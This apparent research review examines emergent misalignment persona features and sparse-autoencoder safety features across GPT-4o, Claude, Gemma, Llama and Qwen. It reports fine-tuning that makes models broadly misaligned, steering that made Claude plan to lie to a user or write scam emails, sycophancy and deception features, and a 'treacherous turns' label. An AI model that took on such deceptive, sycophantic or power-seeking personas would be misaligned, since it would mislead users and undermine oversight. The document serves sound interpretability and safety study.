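OpenAI summarised its study by saying that "a misaligned persona feature controls emergent misalignment", but the open models don't fit this description of a single feature well. Gemma 2's three strongest features each made it respond differently to the same prompt: it declared itself an object of worship, lectured on the proper roles of men and women, or called for collective action. Vetter and colleagues see the pursuit of power in all three, but the responses could also come from several characters that the same judge classifies as misaligned.

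Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the training method matters too. They used no dictionary, and computed the persona direction in Qwen2.5 32B as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. They compared LoRA, which learns a small correction, with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the chat model.

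| Training examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Full fine-tuning taught the model to write insecure code without making it broadly misaligned. LoRA produced broad misalignment in four of five training runs. The rate of misalignment fell as the rank of LoRA's weight update (roughly, the number of separate directions it can use) increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

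Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small correction has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses an existing persona that writes bad code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the separate skill. Bad medical advice is closer to the persona from the start, so both methods end up using it.

GPT-4o is an exception to this pattern, because insecure code did make it misaligned. Wang and colleagues state in an appendix that they used full fine-tuning, so the contrast between the methods doesn't hold for every model. Drake and Eberstadt write that OpenAI hadn't reported whether it changed all of GPT-4o's weights or used something like LoRA. They allow for such a difference between models by supposing that insecure code lies closer to the persona in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

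The persona directions from different training sets also differ. After a correction for the uneven spread of activations, the directions from insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs among four training sets had 0.12 or less. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing the insecure-code direction did not help.

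Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona vector from the chat model before any misaligned training. Adding it made three versions of Qwen misaligned, but removing it from the medically trained model did not reduce misalignment. So a direction that can make a model misaligned isn't necessarily responsible for the misalignment that training produces. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also built a set of persona directions from the original model, and saved them before training any misaligned models so that this training could not influence the choice of directions.

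Drake and Eberstadt also pushed the model away from its persona direction throughout training on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 19% to 28%, while pushing in a random direction lowered it. In the 7B model, pushing away from the persona direction raised misalignment from 24% to 50%. This seemingly paradoxical result may occur because training compensates for the push. Suppose the bad advice is easiest to reproduce at a strength of 3 along the persona direction. If the researchers subtract 4 during training, the model has to learn to add 7, and the 7 remains when they stop subtracting. This explanation would support the persona's causal role in misalignment, but it would also make suppressing a harm feature during training a risky safety measure.

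*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the training damages the model's ability to represent characters. Models trained on insecure code gave ratings clustered near the top of the scale, while models asked to play toxic characters did not. If the models trained on insecure code had simply adopted a toxic persona, the two sets of ratings would probably be more alike.

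### Concept and mechanism

The concept replicates fairly well in open models. Llama, Qwen and both Gemma models have features that respond to evil characters, manipulation or jailbreaks that assign the model a character, and turning some of them up makes the model speak as such a character. So far, the match with GPT-4o is based on comparing feature descriptions. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's feature #10 on public collections of jailbreaks and ordinary instructions, so someone could test Llama's feature 87,027 and Gemma 3's feature 16,410 on the same prompts. An AUROC near 0.96 against ordinary instructions and near 0.93 against other jailbreaks would establish the match much more precisely.

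The evidence is stronger for some parts of the mechanism than for others. Vetter and colleagues reproduced the growth of the features and the effects of turning them up and down, with better controls than the earlier studies. These results are strong, at least for LoRA training on harmful advice.

OpenAI's explanation of why the features grow has been tested less. Wang and colleagues found that turning up #10 in the original GPT-4o made the wrong answers in its training sets more probable and nearly all the sets of correct answers less probable. Training on wrong answers would therefore tend to strengthen the feature. Drake and Eberstadt found a weaker version of this in Qwen, where moving towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code at a rate of 0.52, compared with 0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. Secure code shows 70% of the effect but doesn't make the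 model misaligned, so this measure alone can't explain which training sets do.

The work on open models therefore replicates the concept and the features' causal influence on behaviour. It does not replicate the stronger claim that one persona accounts for emergent misalignment, because the features responsible vary with the model and the persona directions vary with the training examples. For Qwen 32B trained on insecure code, whether the persona is involved at all depends on the training method.

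## Concepts Anthropic reported and what the open dictionaries show

OpenAI's toxic persona, a concept found in a closed model, has fairly close counterparts in open models. A year before OpenAI reported it, Anthropic published a much longer list of concepts in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They reported features for bias, hate, scams, deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and dangerous content, and their appendix lists about 90 features that may matter for safety.

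Anthropic also showed that turning up a few of these features changed Claude's output. With the scam email feature turned up, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. At five times their highest observed strengths, a feature for sycophantic praise made Claude effusively praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses", and a feature for secrecy made it plan to lie to the user. At 20 times its highest observed strength, a hate feature made Claude alternate between racist abuse and attacks on itself for being racist.

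Most of the appendix, however, consists of one-line descriptions that Claude wrote, so much of the evidence about Claude also depends on automatic labels. The main text calls one feature "treacherous turns", while the appendix describes it as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event. Its top passages include a complaint about platforms that add advertising once they dominate their market, which has little to do with an AI system betraying its makers.

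Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of these features. Claude learned from text with many examples of lying, flattery and tyranny, so it is unsurprising that it has features for them. Knowing about lies is also different from being able to lie well or actually lying. They also say their study doesn't show that any of the features is useful for safety.

### Counterparts in Gemma and Llama

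In the table, 34M/15460472 means feature 15,460,472 of Anthropic's 34M dictionary. A Neuronpedia label summarises a feature's activating texts, so the "texts" column includes only texts that researchers have described separately. The "effect" column includes promoted tokens and steering. The last column lists what searches for a counterpart did not find. For bias, hate and dangerous content, the candidates come from published studies rather than searches of Neuronpedia, so a dash in those rows doesn't mean Neuronpedia has no better candidate.

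| Concept in Claude | Matching label | Matching texts | Matching effect on output | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias: gender roles, 34M/1614120 | Vetter and colleagues: Gemma 2 9B chat, 101,487, prescriptive gender morality | Minder and colleagues: Gemma 2 2B crosscoder, 20,384, stereotypes | 101,487 turned up: lectures on the roles of men and women | – |
| Hate: bigoted views, 34M/10007592 | – | Arditi and Chen: Llama 3.1 8B chat, 127,533, just before discriminatory remarks | Goyal and colleagues: Gemma 2 2B, layer 10, 14,326 turned down, less toxic language | – |
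| Scams: scam emails, 34M/15460472 | Neuronpedia: Gemma 2 2B, layer 16, 16K, 7,177 | McDougall and colleagues: Gemma 3, online scams and fraudulent emails | 7,177 promotes "fake", "fraudulent", "scams" | Steering that makes a model write a scam |
| Deception: tricking others, 34M/25989927 | Neuronpedia: Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13, 32K, 14,895; Neuronpedia: layer 23, 32K, 576 | DeLeeuw and colleagues: Gemma 2, 5,665 (secrecy), active during lies | Berg and colleagues: Llama 3.3 70B, "tactical deception", fewer claims of experience | A labelled feature that reliably controls lying |
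| Sycophancy: sycophantic praise, 1M/847723 | Neuronpedia: Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 65K, 99 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18, 32K, 3,094, active after social pressure | 99 promotes "praise", "compliments" | One feature with all three kinds of match |
| Power-seeking: desire to seize power, 34M/25933056 | Neuronpedia: Gemma 2 2B, layer 10, 16K, 10,938; Neuronpedia: first Gemma 2B chat, layer 12, 2,015 | Arditi and Chen: Llama 3.1 8B chat, 16,205, coercive relationships | 16,205 turned up: as ruler, would punish the disobedient | Steering with either labelled feature |
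| Dangerous content: harm and abuse, 1M/954062 | Gemma 3 27B chat, layer 31, 24,919, refusal of harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11, 32K, 10,503, harmful requests | 10,503 contributes to refusals | – |

Scams have the best match. Three different language models each labeled Gemma feature 7,177, and all three labels concern scams or fraud. On its Neuronpedia page, the promoted tokens also include "bogus", "phony" and "pretending", so the feature may cover fakery in general rather than just scam emails. In the Gemma Scope 2 announcement, McDougall and colleagues show a feature that is closer to Anthropic's and is active on "Nigerian Prince", "defrauding" and "spot a scam". Feature 14,325 at layer 16 of the Gemma 3 27B chat model is a narrower candidate. Its label on Neuronpedia is "phishing emails" and its top token is "phishing", but the next few tokens include the French word for "houses"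 and the Portuguese word for "player".

Anthropic turned up one of these features and asked the model for a scam email. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on an open chat model, though Neuronpedia's steering tool would make it quick to try.

Searching for deception features by label gives different results from searching by effect. Llama feature 14,895 has a label about dishonesty, but of its top tokens on Neuronpedia, only the first, "/false" at 0.19, is related to dishonesty. The others are fragments such as "inth" and "ushima". In Julius Han's dictionary for the Llama 3 8B chat model, feature 42,303 at layer 25 promotes "lies" at 0.97, "lie" at 0.95 and "lying" at 0.74, yet its Neuronpedia label is about the expression and competition of ideas. A label search for deception would miss this feature, but that may be the right result. The feature also promotes "lay", which is the past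 tense of "lie" only in the sense of lying down, so it probably represents the verb in all its meanings. In the party game, features with deception labels did little to stop Llama from lying.

### Flattery, agreement and sycophancy

In AI safety, "sycophancy" usually means that a model flatters users or agrees with them against its better judgement. Anthropic's list includes features for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and saying "me too". Gemma feature 99 only partly matches sycophantic praise. One of its labels mentions flattery, but the tokens the feature promotes on Neuronpedia, including "praise" at 2.16 and "admiration" at 1.48, would fit a sincere review just as well.

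*Refusal and sycophancy under LlamaScope* looked for features linked to agreement under pressure. It gave the Llama 3.1 8B chat model multiple-choice questions that the model could answer, then added a sentence saying that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. It took the features closest to the difference in mean activations with and without that sentence, and estimated which ones contributed most to the model's answer. The top feature, 3,094 at layer 18, had a strength of 1.02 with the pressure and 0.096 without it at the same token. But it was also active on logic and mathematical notation, so turning it down would probably affect more than sycophancy.

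The features that change sycophancy most reliably may represent something other than sycophancy. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, looked for features of "addressivity", the property of being directed at someone. They compared feature strengths on identical texts under two instructions, to respond to a user or to continue the passage, and steered with the feature that differed most between them. In the Gemma 2 9B chat model, steering with this feature (13,559 at layer 9) made the model abandon 85% of its correct answers when a user objected, up from 75%. Across all their features and measures, steering had a significant effect in the predicted direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for the Gemma chat model and 54 of 60 for the Llama one. Random features had no such effect.

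In the base models, only 4 of 64 comparisons did so. Weaker steering may explain some of this contrast, since Sun and colleagues used strengths of 1 to 7 in the base models and up to 70 in the chat models. They also steered the base and chat versions with one base-model feature and counted how often each took the user's side in personal disputes where human readers had blamed the user. The rate rose by 37 percentage points in the Llama chat model and by 20 in the Llama base model. In Gemma, it rose by 8 points in the chat model and by less than 1 in the base model.

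Another possibility is that sycophancy is spread over many features. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, trained a probe on Gemma Scope features from several layers, mapped its weights onto individual neurons, and retrained about 3% of Gemma's neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, sycophantic choices fell from about 90% to 50% on questions about philosophy and language research, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. The same method without a dictionary gave a similar pattern, so the result is weak evidence on whether Gemma Scope contains sycophancy features.

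### Dangerous requests, power, bias and hate

When a user asked Claude how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. Llama feature 10,503 seems to have a similar role. *Refusal and sycophancy under LlamaScope* found that it was the top contributor to refusals at layer 11 and was most active on the marker ending the user's turn. Its activation on that marker was 23.75 for a request about identity theft and 22.12 for one about hacking, but no more than 2.98 for harmless prompts, including one about the difference between a virus and a worm.

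Anthropic's feature and the Llama feature are a better match than most because they are similar in both the texts that activate them and their role in refusals. However, Anthropic described its feature mainly from web text, while the Llama feature was described from chat prompts. Measuring the Llama feature's activations on web pages about drugs and theft would show whether the two also match there.

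The power-seeking labels are less specific. Gemma feature 10,938 concerns control and dominance in politics and society, and feature 2,015 of the first Gemma 2B concerns a character's wish for superiority and victory, which might come from sports stories. The Llama feature that made the model a vindictive ruler came from the persona experiments, not from a search for power-seeking, and so did the gender morality feature in the bias row. For hate, the Gemma feature that reduced toxicity was found with swear words, and nobody has tested it on polite bigotry.

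### What makes two features the same

Two features could count as the same if they are active on the same texts, have the same effect on output, or point in the same direction. Comparing directions is the most precise test, but it works only within one model. The first number in Claude's residual stream has no relation to the first number in Gemma's, so the cosine similarity between a Claude feature's decoder direction and a Gemma feature's would be meaningless even if the vectors had the same length.

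Steering effects are also hard to compare because steering strengths are measured in different units. Anthropic uses multiples of a feature's highest observed activation. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that all the Gemma Scope decoder directions it checked have length 1, while those it checked in Llama Scope range from 0.87 to 2.14. Adding 10 times the stored vector therefore moves the model's activations by 10 units in Gemma and by 8.7 to 21.4 units in Llama.

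Even within one model, dictionaries disagree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. To compare a pair, they matched each feature in one dictionary with a single feature in the other so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible. The procedure, called the Hungarian algorithm, sometimes passes over the most similar pair. Suppose the similarities are:

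| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. Matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm selects the second matching.

Paulo and Belrose matched the features twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For two dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For dictionaries of 32,000 features on the smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. An earlier post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, reported 53% for the same kind of experiment. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no partner in any of the other eight.

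Many unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. But the feature matched with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear label and convincing example texts therefore don't show that another training run would produce the same feature.

The overlap fell as dictionaries got wider and rose with longer training. It was also higher with the older method Anthropic used, which penalises the sum of feature strengths, than with TopK. Anthropic's features might therefore be more stable than Llama Scope's, but Anthropic's dictionaries are also far wider than any that Paulo and Belrose compared.

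### How a concept can recur without its feature

Suppose one dictionary has a broad scam feature, while another has three narrow ones for email scams, investment fraud and romance scams. Each narrow direction is 0.6 of the broad direction plus 0.8 of a direction of its own, and the broad direction and these three added directions are all at right angles to one another. Each narrow feature then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the broad feature, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so the broad feature has no match. But the sum of the three narrow directions has a similarity of 1.8/√(1.8² + 3 × 0.8²), or about 0.79, so together they represent the broad concept better than any one of them does.

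In this example, both dictionaries contain the concept of scams, but they split it into different features. Someone who looked for a single matching feature in the second dictionary would wrongly conclude that it lacks the concept. They would avoid this mistake by training a probe on a few of the second dictionary's features and checking whether it predicts the first dictionary's scam feature.

The 30% figure also shows how loose the matches in the table are. If each of Anthropic's seven concepts had an independent 30% chance of a strict match in a new dictionary, the chance of all seven having one would be about 1 in 4,600. Yet it's easy to find a feature related to each concept in Gemma or Llama, because a similar topic is a much weaker requirement than a similar direction.

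Repeated features within one suite also need to be counted carefully. Neuronpedia shows a feature at layer 40 of Gemma 2 9B that promotes "scam" at 1.80 and one at layer 39 that promotes it at 1.73. Both also suppress the Turkish word for "archived", which has nothing to do with scams, by almost the same amount (0.57 and 0.56). The two directions are probably nearly identical. The residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, and Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every Gemma Scope dictionary from the same random seed. The two features are better treated as one finding than as two.

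### Evidence that models share features

A stronger reason to expect counterparts comes from work that carries features from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, fitted a map between two models' residual streams:

h(large) ≈ h(small) P + b

P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. They fitted a second map in the other direction at the same time, with a penalty that encourages each map to undo the other. Because the maps are so simple, they can work only if the two models represent information in similar ways.

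For Gemma 2, researchers connected layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 33 of the 9B model. Running the first part of the 9B model and then the last part of the 2B model gave a loss of 2.73, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone. Running the first part of the 2B model and then the last part of the 9B model did worse, with a loss of 3.28 compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone. The small model's activations apparently lack some of the information that the large model's later layers use.

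The same maps can translate a whole dictionary. A dictionary that Chen and colleagues translated from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left about 42% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as a dictionary leaves on its own model. Part of the reason is that the translated features can use at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. Starting training from a translated dictionary still helped on two small Pythia models, where it cut the computing power needed to reach a given quality by 30–50%.

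Moral concepts may transfer less consistently than grammatical ones. Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-2 features by having a language model change a sentence's subject but keep its structure. They treated features that stayed active as structural and the rest as semantic. The structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well, while the semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. Features for cruelty or scams are semantic, so we can't tell from the average result whether they would transfer very well or badly.

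*Interpretability of LLM Deception* reports that when 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families were induced to lie knowingly, their activations developed through the same three stages. The study did not use dictionaries, so its results are evidence for a shared process for lying but not for a shared deception feature.

These results are compatible with the low agreement between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues tested whether two models' activation spaces line up as a whole, while Paulo and Belrose tested whether two dictionaries divide one space in the same way. Claude, Gemma and Llama could plausibly all represent scams similarly while their dictionaries split the concept differently. But Chen and colleagues compared models only within families that share a tokeniser, so their work doesn't directly support a match between Gemma and Llama,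 let alone with Claude.

### What biases the comparison

People look for counterparts because they have read Anthropic's list, and a large dictionary has a feature for almost any common topic. Suppose that 90% of ordinary topics, such as beekeeping or tax returns, have a matching label somewhere in Gemma Scope. There would then be a 48% chance of finding matches for all seven safety concepts, even if they were no more likely to have one than ordinary topics. Nobody seems to have measured the actual rate.

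Having more dictionaries makes accidental matches more likely. If a misleading label for some concept had an independent 10% chance of appearing at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, there would be a 94% chance of at least one appearing. One misleading label is "cruelty", given to a feature that promotes words beginning with "Cr".

People rarely publish negative results. Someone who searches Neuronpedia for "biding time" and finds nothing has little reason to write about it. DeLeeuw and colleagues are unusual in reporting deception features that didn't work. Anthropic's evidence is selective too. When Templeton and colleagues compared features with simpler steering vectors, they used seven cases in which steering with the feature had already succeeded.

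Other biases make matches harder to find. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but it is probably larger than most of the open models. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's 34M-feature dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, but the remaining 12 million or so still far outnumber the roughly one million in the widest Gemma dictionaries. A narrow concept such as hiding one's strength until the right moment may not get its own feature in a dictionary of 16,000 features. On the other hand, Anthropic covered only one layer, while the open suites cover many.

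*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) chose sycophancy features in Gemma, Llama and Qwen by their labels, which is another such bias. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled Gemma Scope features using datasets of texts already sorted by concept, instead of asking a language model to describe the features. With these labels, the features steered much better than an earlier benchmark had suggested, though still not as well as a prompt. Some apparent failures of open features may therefore have occurred because researchers picked the wrong features.

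Outsiders can't correct for this in Anthropic's closed dictionaries because they have only the published examples. But Templeton and colleagues took those examples from the Pile and Common Crawl, which are both public, so anyone can run the same passages through Gemma or Llama.

### What a fair test would fix in advance

Those passages make a fairer comparison possible. Before looking at any open feature, researchers would write down:

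- the concepts, including Anthropic's more unusual ones, and an equal number of harmless topics of similar frequency
- the models, layers and dictionaries
- the rule for choosing one candidate per dictionary, without using its label
- the scores that count as a match on texts and on output
- the steering strengths, measured by how far they move the activations, and the random features for comparison

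To find a scam feature in an open dictionary, researchers could use half of Anthropic's scam passages to choose the feature that best separates them from ordinary text. They would then test it on the other half, mixed with near misses such as genuine emails from banks and news reports about fraud. An AUROC of, say, 0.9 on this mixture could count as a match in which texts activate the feature. To test its effect on output, they would turn up the feature in a chat model, ask for a scam email, and have judges who don't know which feature was used rate the replies. If the dictionary has split the concept across several features, they would use a small probe on those features instead.

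The harmless topics would show how often the procedure finds a match for an arbitrary topic. Repeating it with a second dictionary would show how much the results depend on the random seed. Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient choice because both OpenMOSS and EleutherAI have trained dictionaries on its base version. Where the two cover the same layer and position, researchers could also compare the directions of the chosen features, which they can't do with Claude's. They would publish the result for every concept, including those with no match.
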